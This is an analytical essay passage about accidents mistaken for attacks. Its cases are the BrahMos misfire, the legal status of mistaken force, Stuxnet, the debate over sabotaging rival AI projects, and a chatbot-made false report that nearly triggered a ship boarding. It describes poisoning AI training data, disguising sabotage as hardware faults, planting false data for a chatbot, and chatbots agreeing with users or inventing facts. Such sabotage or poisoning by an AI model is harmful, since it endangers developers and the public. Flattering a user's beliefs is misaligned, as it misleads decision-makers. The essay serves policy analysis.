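Pakistan's military announced the incident on 10 March, at what Dawn (2022) called a hurriedly arranged news conference. According to the Stimson Center, the military's spokesman said that the missile was unarmed and that the military was not attributing any intention to India, leaving New Delhi to explain.

India first commented on 11 March, two days after the launch. Its defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Pakistan replied the next day with a list of questions, given in its Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022). Pakistan asked how the missile came to turn towards its territory, why it had not self-destructed, why India had stayed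 silent until Pakistan spoke, and whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling it. Pakistan told India's chargé d'affaires that an internal inquiry was not enough and demanded a joint one.

On 15 March India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Parliament that India had released the missile inadvertently and that the government was reviewing its procedures, according to PRS Legislative Research (2022). The Wire noted that he no longer mentioned a malfunction, which senior officers took as a hint of human error. In August the air force dismissed three officers after its inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports. Asia News Network's *Pakistan rejects India’s ‘purported closure’ of inquiry into missile accidentally fired* (2022) reports that Pakistan rejected what it called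 India's "purported closure" of the matter and repeated its demand for a joint investigation, but India never agreed to one.

More details came out because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. The air force's inquiry had heard 16 witnesses and blamed "combat connectors" that had stayed attached to a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. In the air force's account, quoted in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), the crew knew the connectors were attached and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching". Apparently somebody gave a launch command during an exercise, and the command would have been harmless with the connectors off. The launch would be an accident only if the commander expected nothing to happen. If he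 meant to fire, it was an unauthorized act, a possibility Pakistan raised when it asked about rogue elements.

Sharma disputes the air force's account. He says the procedures did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles, and that his commanding officer changed the mission without telling him. Published reports also disagree about the launch site. The Week places it at Suratgarh, which is in a different state from Sirsa and Ambala.

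India had reasons to keep the evidence to itself whether or not it was telling the truth. Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* reports that India told the court it had avoided a court martial partly because other countries wanted to know the practical details of the firing. India also had a commercial reason to blame the crew rather than the missile. Six weeks before the launch, it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that a technical fault would be worse for exports than a careless crew. A government selling an AI-guided weapon would have the same reason to blame its operators.

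The change in India's explanation from malfunction to human error is weak evidence of deceit, because an honest government that speaks before its inquiry has finished will often have to correct itself. But the change did not help India's credibility. The Pakistani analyst Ul Hassan still doubted that the launch was an accident in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (2024). The best evidence for India's claim was that a single unarmed missile, fired at no particular target, would have achieved little as an attack. India might have been testing Pakistan's air defences, as Baev suspected Russia of doing in Poland, but it would have risked a war to collect a few minutes of radar data.

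### The agreements and the hotline

India and Pakistan had several arrangements for avoiding misunderstandings. Most of them did not cover an accidental launch of a conventional cruise missile.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Did it apply to the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations, since 1971 | Urgent military matters | Yes, but India did not use it |
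| Airspace agreement, 1991 | Airspace violations, mainly by military aircraft. The state at fault investigates inadvertent ones promptly and tells the other air force the results | Doubtful, since its detailed rules concern aircraft |
| Lahore memorandum, 1999 | Immediate notice of accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war | Arguably |
| Hotline between foreign secretaries, agreed in 2004 | Misunderstandings and nuclear risks | Yes, but there is no sign that India used it |
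| Agreement on missile tests, 2005 | Advance notice of ballistic missile tests | No, since the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this was no test |
| Agreement on nuclear weapon accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons | No, if the BrahMos is purely conventional |

Sources disagree on whether the missile, a BrahMos, can carry a nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* reports that an unnamed Pakistani official told Reuters it could. The Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence of that, and US air force intelligence lists the missile as conventional.

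The army hotline had no such gap. India did not use it, and air force officials hurried to shut down their other missile systems, according to NDTV's *Indian Missile Accident Nearly Led to Pak Retaliation*, which relays Bloomberg's report. Khan, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, argues that India should have used the existing channels. A call would probably have come too late to affect what Pakistan did while the missile was in the air, but it could have arrived before Pakistan decided whether to fire back. An attacker could make the same call, so it would have proved little about intent. But India could have said that the missile was unarmed and that no others were coming, and Pakistan could have checked both within minutes.

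### What a crisis would have changed

Pakistan could wait because relations were fairly calm, the missile carried no warhead and nobody died. India's admission then let both governments close the matter. In a crisis, missiles on mobile launchers would probably be armed and have real targets loaded, so an accidental launch would avoid deaths only by luck. India could still admit a mistake, but Pakistan would have less reason to believe it.

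Bayes' theorem shows how much it mattered that the missile landed during a calm period. Suppose a lone missile that hits nothing important is ten times as likely after an accident as after an attack. If Pakistan initially puts the probability of an attack at 2%, this evidence lowers it to 0.2%. If Pakistan starts at 80%, as it might in the middle of a border war, the same evidence lowers it only to 29%, which is high when the next missile might carry a nuclear warhead. In an earlier confrontation, Pakistan had convened the authority that controls its nuclear weapons as a signal to India.

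Pakistan now has more reason than in 2022 to suspect that an incoming Indian missile is an attack. In the four-day conflict of May 2025, India deliberately fired cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, at Pakistan for the first time, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*. Pakistan attacked BrahMos storage sites in return (Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*).

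One strike during the fighting in that conflict was also said to be an accident. An Indian Harop, an Israeli-designed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, hit Kirana Hills, an area linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. An Indian air marshal said at the time that India had not targeted the hills. No explanation came until August 2026, when the retired general Anil Chauhan said that the drone had searched for radars near Sargodha, found none and come down when its fuel ran low (The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026)).

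Another retired Indian general, Dhruv Katoch, accepted that India had not meant to hit the hills but said that the drone had hit them "very, very accurately" (IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026)). Judging a strike's accuracy requires knowing the aiming point, which only India knew. Pakistan had to decide how to respond in May 2025 without the explanation, which came fifteen months later.

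Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, expect AI in targeting and early warning to make close calls like the one in 2022 more common. Such cases could also be harder to explain than India's, which was explained by connectors and the actions of three officers.

### Can an accident be an armed attack?

Pakistan's statement of 12 March warned that a misinterpretation could lead it to fire back in self-defence. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another and preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Neither provision mentions intent. A Just Security article on Russian drones over Europe concludes that the law is unclear on whether the ban covers unintended force, and gives AI as a reason to settle the question. Legal scholars are still working on it. Pobjie's *Elements of 'Use of Force'* (2024) examines intention alongside the effects and gravity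 of an act, and Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (2026) examines intention and causation where AI is involved.

The argument for requiring intent is that self-defence exists to stop an attacker, and a state that fires a missile by mistake isn't attacking anyone. The International Court of Justice gave this some support in 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, when it said it knew too little about the circumstances and possible motives of some border raids to decide whether they were armed attacks. The argument against is that the victim can see the damage but not the intent. If the ban on the use of force didn't cover unintended acts, a state could disguise an attack as an accident just by denying that it meant any harm.

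The disagreement matters less in practice because self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Once a stray missile has landed and no more are coming, retaliation protects nobody, however lawyers classify the first strike. The victim therefore needs to know the other side's intent to judge whether another strike is likely. A state may, however, shoot down an incoming missile over its own territory without knowing why the missile is there.

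The BrahMos incident was probably not serious enough to count as an "armed attack", whatever India intended. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the most serious uses of force, and damage to a wall falls far short of that. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. India still violated Pakistan's sovereignty, since such a violation does not require proof of hostile intent.

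### Who has to prove it

The state that claims self-defence bears the burden of proof. The Court applied this rule in its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, on events during the Iran–Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and in April 1988 a mine badly damaged the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. Each time, the United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms within four days. The Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible and that Iran's acts amounted to armed attacks, and that it had not done so.

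Other mines in the area where the frigate was hit carried serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". In a separate opinion, Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticized the Court for not saying how much proof would have been enough.

On intent, the Court observed that a missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, and that nobody had shown that an earlier mine was laid specifically to harm American ships. Some lawyers conclude that an armed attack requires intent. It seems more plausible that the Court was asking only whether the United States was the victim of an attack or had been caught up in somebody else's war, since the Gulf was full of ships from many countries. On that narrower reading, a state whose own territory is hit by a missile may not need to prove that anyone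 aimed at it.

The ruling is still discouraging for State B, whose frigate lost eleven sailors to State A's patrol vessel, because the logs that might prove an attack are in A's naval base. The Corfu Channel judgment of 1949 offers B some help. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the proof would be. B could argue for the same treatment because A alone controls the software and logs, but the Court has never ruled on that. A judgment would also take years, and B's government has perhaps a day to decide how to respond. The Oil Platforms judgment came fifteen years after the last American strike.

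### Two warships in innocent passage

A state can also use force in self-defence because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact, and legal scholars have begun to examine what happens when a military AI system makes one. In one scenario, State A keeps a fleet of armed underwater vehicles at sea indefinitely, set to fire missiles at the source of any attack or imminent threat. The vehicles have passed the navy's standard tests. Two of State B's warships cross A's territorial waters in innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to sail through as long as they do not threaten the coastal state. The vehicles malfunction, mistake the ships for attackers and sink both.

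On the strictest view, A broke the law when its missiles hit. The Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and none had occurred. Oil Platforms partly supports this view, because the Court called the test of necessity strict and objective, with no room for a state's discretion.

Other lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts this for on-the-spot reactions made without time to deliberate. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, likewise judges a decision by the information available when the state made it. Some state practice also supports this view. After the crew of a US cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down in 1988, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible. Britain, France, Japan and several other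 governments seemed to agree.

This excuse is hard to apply to the underwater vehicles, because they hold no honest belief about the warships for a court to examine. The question becomes whether A acted reasonably when it built, tested and deployed them, including whether it had enough good training data and tested them in realistic conditions. A more demanding standard would require extra checks, such as having friendly hackers attack the system and testing it against a simulated adversary. A would probably fail that standard, since such tests should have revealed that the vehicles mistake a passing warship for an attacker.

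A would have to prove that it took care, using test reports and training records, but India withheld its evidence even in a case about connectors. A government that refuses to open its files could lose the legal excuse even if its engineers did everything right, so it has at least some reason to open them.

If the law excuses reasonable mistakes, two countries could end up fighting although neither had broken it. If A's vehicles sink two of B's warships by mistake, B may reasonably conclude that A has started a war and strike A's naval base. The rule that excuses A's mistake could then excuse B's. The strict rule avoids that result, but B would have to hold back until it was certain that A had started a war, which few governments would do.

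### Responsibility for a malfunction

State A could not escape responsibility just by blaming the software. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their instructions. It would be odd to hold a state less responsible for its navy's machines than for its sailors. Whether A's act was wrongful depends on the rule that applies. If the ban on force applies regardless of fault, A is responsible even for a malfunction. If the ban allows for reasonable mistakes, A is responsible only if it was careless, though it may owe compensation even if it was not.

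A state might plead force majeure, which excuses it when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The excuse fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A malfunction in a state's own weapon will rarely qualify, and India could hardly have used the excuse, because its own crew left the connectors attached. Ukraine would have a better claim for drones that Russian jamming pushed into Estonia, but it knows about the jamming and keeps sending drones along the same coast.

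The excuse is most plausible after sabotage. In a variant of the scenario, another state poisons the training data of A's vehicles, which then fire on a neighbour's naval centre and a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers. If the poisoning happened before A's tests, and a careful navy would have caught it, A is probably responsible. If the saboteur got past reasonable security after the tests, A can reasonably argue that it had lost control of its weapons. The saboteur's responsibility for the deaths depends largely on whether it could foresee that the vehicles would fire on others. The neighbour has just lost a ship and may be preparing to retaliate, so A would need to contact it at once and probably show it the forensic evidence.

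A third variant involves no malfunction or sabotage. A's vehicles approach some of B's just outside A's territorial waters and scan them with active sonar. B's vehicles jam the sonar. A's have learned to treat jamming as hostile, so they fire warning shots, and B's sink whatever shoots in their direction. Every vehicle has behaved as trained, and neither government wanted a fight. Ten years ago such an encounter might have been rare enough to count as force majeure. Now that several navies operate underwater vehicles, a state that sends armed ones to sea should expect them to meet others, and should have tested what happens when they do.

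## Sabotage made to look like equipment failure: Stuxnet and plans to disable rival AI projects

Engineers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz seem to have mistaken an attack for a run of accidents, whereas Pakistan could have mistaken an accident for an attack. The Natanz attack used Stuxnet, malicious software that made equipment malfunction and disguised the sabotage. Stuxnet used no AI. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

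### Centrifuges that were always breaking

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Too much speed or pressure can wreck the rotor. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes Iran's standard model, the IR-1, as an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran could build centrifuges faster than they broke, so it accepted constant losses. A protection system isolated failing machines, which appeared as grey dots on the control-room screens. Two of these dots are visible in an official press photo of a presidential visit in 2008, which suggests how normal failures had become.

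An early version of Stuxnet was active by late 2007. It disturbed the flow of gas in a third of one module of 2,952 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) points out that this could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough of them to make the operators suspicious. The software also took over the monitoring system, so the plant appeared to the operators to be running normally.

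A later version of Stuxnet, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes a cycle of about eight weeks in which the software sped the motors up for 15 minutes and, some four weeks later, slowed them down for 50. The software also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. The motors ran normally for the rest of the cycle, so an engineer who measured their speed at a random moment had less than one chance in a thousand of seeing anything wrong. Inspecting the control equipment would not have helped either, because the software hid its changes there, according to the security company Symantec's analysis, *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011).

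### How many were lost

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran has counted the broken rotors, so the figure is inferred from quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors record how many cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) are installed and running. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in module A26 were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11, which held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines, presumably because they had broken. Other modules may also have lost centrifuges that Iran replaced before the inspectors returned.

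Officials close to the agency said that up to 10% of IR-1s failed in an ordinary year. Natanz had 8,692 installed at its peak, so at that rate about 180 would have failed anyway in the roughly eleven weeks when the worst damage happened. A loss of 1,000 is between five and six times that. The damage stands out much less over a longer period. A later analysis by the same institute, which the Iran Times reported, estimated that routine operation had also broken about 1,000 centrifuges.

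A bad batch of parts could also explain the losses. Albright and colleagues thought this less likely, because an older module had run fairly well and faulty parts would not explain why A26 worked for months before it failed. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers that Stuxnet looked for, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same winter. In December 2010 they called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" but said questions remained. By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated as fact that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner was more cautious in 2013, writing that the problems could in theory have had a completely different cause, since nobody had published how many of the plant's controllers were infected.

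### How outsiders found the cause

Stuxnet was discovered because it spread to ordinary Windows computers far from Natanz, not because centrifuges broke. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010 because of the unusual way it spread. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran. Symantec's researchers had also found that the software altered industrial controllers, but they did not yet know what kind of plant it targeted.

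A motor frequency in Stuxnet's code suggested that its target was Iran's IR-1 centrifuges. After slowing a motor down, the software returned it to 1,064 hertz. In 2008 an official from a government that followed Iran's programme closely had told Albright's institute that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency. On 23 November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Iran had caught the virus before it could do any harm. But less than a week later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

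The public took about a year to learn why the centrifuges broke. The early version of Stuxnet stayed hidden for longer. Somebody submitted a sample to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it until Symantec worked out what it did about five years later. It is not publicly known when Iran's own engineers first suspected sabotage. Salehi credited their vigilance, but Iran kept installing centrifuges while A26 was failing, as one would expect if the engineers blamed the machines.

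If Stuxnet had stayed inside Natanz, outsiders might still be blaming faulty parts. The physical evidence was consistent with both faulty parts and sabotage, and a copy of the code settled the question. Langner suspects that by 2009 the attackers no longer cared much about being discovered, so a more careful saboteur might not have left a copy behind.

### Suspicion after Stuxnet

Once people knew such an attack was possible, they began to suspect it in other failures. In mid-November 2010 Iran stopped enrichment at Natanz and gave no reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in the subtitle of *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible. A month later their institute still could not say whether the software had damaged the plant again or Iran had stopped work to remove it. It also did not know whether Stuxnet was the reason the centrifuges had enriched less efficiently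 for much of 2010. A year earlier, most observers would probably have blamed both problems on poor engineering.

When Natanz lost power in April 2021, commentators were discussing sabotage within days. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* set out what was known and unknown that week. Albright suspected that the blackout had destroyed centrifuges, because they have to slow down gradually. The suspicion may well have been right. Neither the 2010 halt nor the blackout has been proven to be an innocent failure that people mistook for an attack.

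In November 2011 a pump failed at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois, and the utility's logs showed a connection from Russia five months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported a foreign cyberattack, but the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of one. The connection came from a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday in Russia. Investigators could establish this because the utility opened its records and the contractor came forward, but a rival state would be much less likely to cooperate in this way.

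### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between states racing to build advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, warns that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The paper argues that rivals would disable the project before it reached that level, and that a state which expects this will not make the attempt. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

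*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an escalation from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks and finally hostilities that go beyond AI. In the first step, a state would secretly degrade a rival's training runs, for instance by corrupting the training data.

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. While training one of its Llama 3 models in 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware faults. Suppose, for illustration, that a run fails 400 times and a saboteur caused four of the failures. A test that catches all four but also flags 2% of the ordinary failures would flag about twelve in total. If the developer blamed a rival for all twelve, it would be wrong about eight of them.

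### A threat the victim may not notice

Sabotage can deter a rival government only if that government expects sabotage if it continues its AI project and believes the sabotage will end if it stops. If its engineers blame a bad batch of chips, they will replace the chips and carry on. They may lose weeks, but their government will not have been warned. Sabotage that the victim easily recognizes does serve as a warning, but it also gives the victim a reason to retaliate and shows it which weakness to repair.

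The saboteur could admit the attack in private, but a state could just as easily take credit for a failure it had nothing to do with. Proving the claim would reveal how the saboteur got in. Even an unproven claim may do some damage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could merely claim to have planted hidden code in American models, which might keep the United States from trusting them with sensitive work.

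Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a high risk of sabotage makes a project less attractive whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This is correct, since a government may refuse to fund a project that will probably fail, whoever is to blame. But at Natanz the victim had to discover that there had been an attack before it could ask who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that if other communication fails, early attacks "act as a message that a line has been crossed". An attack that looks like a hardware fault cannot send that message. Their reply therefore works better for open cyberattacks than for the covert sabotage that is supposed to come first.

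Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet is a discouraging precedent because it may have delayed the programme but did not persuade Iran to stop. It slowed the expansion of Natanz, but Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium, as Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported. In June 2025 the United States bombed the plant openly.

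### Other objections and replies

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. MIRI's David Abecassis also cites tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going, though Abecassis concedes that the sample is small.

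Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a rival. The rival has to spend money on defences, and if it carries on despite mounting pressure, other states learn that its intentions are hostile. Carrying on reveals hostile intent, again, only if the rival knows it is under pressure. A government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck will carry on, and the saboteur may take this for defiance and escalate.

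Uncertainty about who was responsible could also lead a state to blame the wrong rival. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state under nuclear attack can usually tell who launched the missiles, while an attack that uses advanced AI could be much harder to trace. Russia, which has little chance of winning an AI race, could sabotage an American project and let China take the blame.

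A saboteur can also misjudge its target. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, though China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That seems fair as a point about spying on a rival's progress, but a declared policy of sabotage also changes how developers interpret their own failures. If China had announced that it would degrade American training runs, American officials would have more reason to blame China for the next one that collapsed.

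*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better security could make things worse. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage in secret, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja partly anticipate this and advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which in effect means leaving their most valuable research open to attack.

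Delaney put the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. This is the product of a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then resort to effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

MIRI asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Perhaps states see no need yet. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no sabotage has occurred, because successful covert sabotage would look like ordinary training problems.

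### Resilience as an alternative

In 2026, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, proposed making AI projects harder to disable instead of threatening to disable them. Mazarr, who had warned with two colleagues that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", suggests in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. Each would also disperse and protect its computing infrastructure and get better at tracing attacks to their source. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) likewise argues for a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

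Resilience also makes it less urgent to know whether a failure was sabotage. A developer that can restore a damaged model in a day can take a month to investigate what went wrong. Schelling made a similar argument about nuclear alarms. The investigation may still fail, but nobody has to act on a guess in the meantime.

The promise not to interfere is the weaker part of Mazarr's plan, and he accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries. Because training runs also fail without sabotage, either country could miss a secret breach by the other or suspect one that never happened.

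## The false AI-assisted report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces reportedly prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. An AI system made the central mistake, unlike in the cases of the stray drones, the BrahMos missile and Stuxnet, which involved little or no AI. Officers believed a false report and acted on it, but no weapon malfunctioned.

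### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with what happened. That spring, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

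The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command. According to Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, the analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

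The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. A commander who saw the chatbot's answer on a screen would probably have asked who had checked it.

Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had been used and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the ship continued on its commercial voyage.

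It is unclear why the officials looked again. The safeguards worked, though late, if every boarding requires such a review, but if somebody happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), credits a senior analyst who reread the report, but the English-language retellings mention no such person. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

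### What is confirmed

This account comes entirely from anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). 虎嗅网 quotes China's foreign ministry spokesperson as answering, "I am not aware of the situation you mention."

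These responses prove little. The Pentagon would avoid discussing a classified operation whether or not the story was true, and Beijing may have known nothing about it until CNN published its report.

Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, not confirming it. Some details also changed in the retelling. 环球时报, the Chinese edition of Global Times, reported in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) that the ship was supposedly taking the components to Iran, but AFP noted that CNN had not specified the ship's destination.

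CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, whether the cargo posed any threat, or which AI system the analyst had used. One source called the report "entirely false", but something in the manifest may still have led to the mistake. Vacuum pumps and frequency converters, for example, are used in both enrichment plants and ordinary factories.

The same source said the episode "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. An inspection in a Saudi port found none. Washington refused to apologize because it had acted in good faith, and the quarrel stayed diplomatic. In spring 2026 Beijing expressed only "concern" after media reported that the United States had seized an Iranian cargo ship, according to Xinhua's *China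 expresses concern over US interception of ship heading towards Iranian port* (2026). But Beijing would have had to react more strongly to armed Americans on a Chinese ship, especially if they had hurt any of the crew.

### A deliberate act on a false belief

"Accident" is a poor word for what nearly happened. India's government said it had never decided to fire the BrahMos, so it could try to prove its innocence by showing that nobody gave such an order. In the Chinese ship case, Washington would have deliberately put armed troops on this particular ship without knowing it was innocent. The boarding would also have been authorized, because the troops would have been following their commanders' orders, although the analyst may have broken rules on using AI.

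In a deadlier case from the same war, American forces struck an Iranian school after missing a note that identified it as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. They struck the building deliberately but were wrong about what it was. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

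A boarding based on a false report would have been more awkward to excuse than a misfire, because after a misfire a government can say it would never have fired on purpose. Washington would have had to admit that it boarded the ship deliberately and argue that this would have been right if the report had been true. Even if Beijing had accepted that explanation, it would have learned that the United States was ready to board Chinese ships by force on intelligence that nobody had properly checked.

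The remedy is also harder for a rival to see. A state whose missile misfired can change its launchers or maintenance rules and show a rival the changes, but the United States would have had to promise to check its intelligence more carefully. According to Schuler, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, so it is unclear who could make that promise for all of them.

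Legally, this would be a mistake of fact. Unlike the underwater vehicles, the commanders held a belief, and a court could examine whether it was reasonable. It would be hard to argue that it was, since officials found the error once they looked closely. Blaming the chatbot would not help much. The defence correspondent Livingstone quotes Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, who said of lethal strikes that a commander will ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer".

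Maritime law provides for mistaken suspicions. In wartime, warships may stop and search neutral merchant ships they reasonably suspect of carrying contraband to the enemy. In peacetime, a state that boards a foreign ship on a suspicion that proves unfounded may owe compensation. If US forces had boarded the ship, Washington could have offered to pay without first establishing who or what had made the mistake.

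When people must decide whether to act on an error, they also have more time to catch it than they would with a stray missile. A boarding needs aircraft, troops and a plan, and while people prepare these, someone can ask where the report came from.

### Four ways to read a boarding

If the officials had not looked again, armed Americans would have searched a Chinese ship for nuclear components that were probably not there. Beijing could have explained the search in at least four ways.

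A model error fits CNN's account most closely, and it would not require anyone to have had a motive. Chatbots sometimes make up facts or draw confident conclusions from ambiguous material, and this one may have done either with a cargo description.

The analyst may be more to blame, for instance for asking a leading question or leaving out the chatbot's caveats. Defense One (2026) describes research that makes this plausible. Researchers at Wharton found that people rely on a chatbot's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which they call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence and reinforces their biases. An analyst who already suspects a ship may reveal the suspicion in the question, get an answer that agrees, and take it as confirmation. It may then be impossible to say whether the analyst or the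 model made the mistake. Beijing might not care much which it was, since neither would involve hostile intent by the American government.

Someone else may have planted the data. The chatbot drew partly on public sources, so anyone who wanted the ship stopped, or wanted the United States and China to clash, could have put false shipping records online. They could also have sent fake messages for American eavesdroppers to intercept. The chatbot might then have worked as intended, accurately summarizing false information. The published accounts mention no sign of this.

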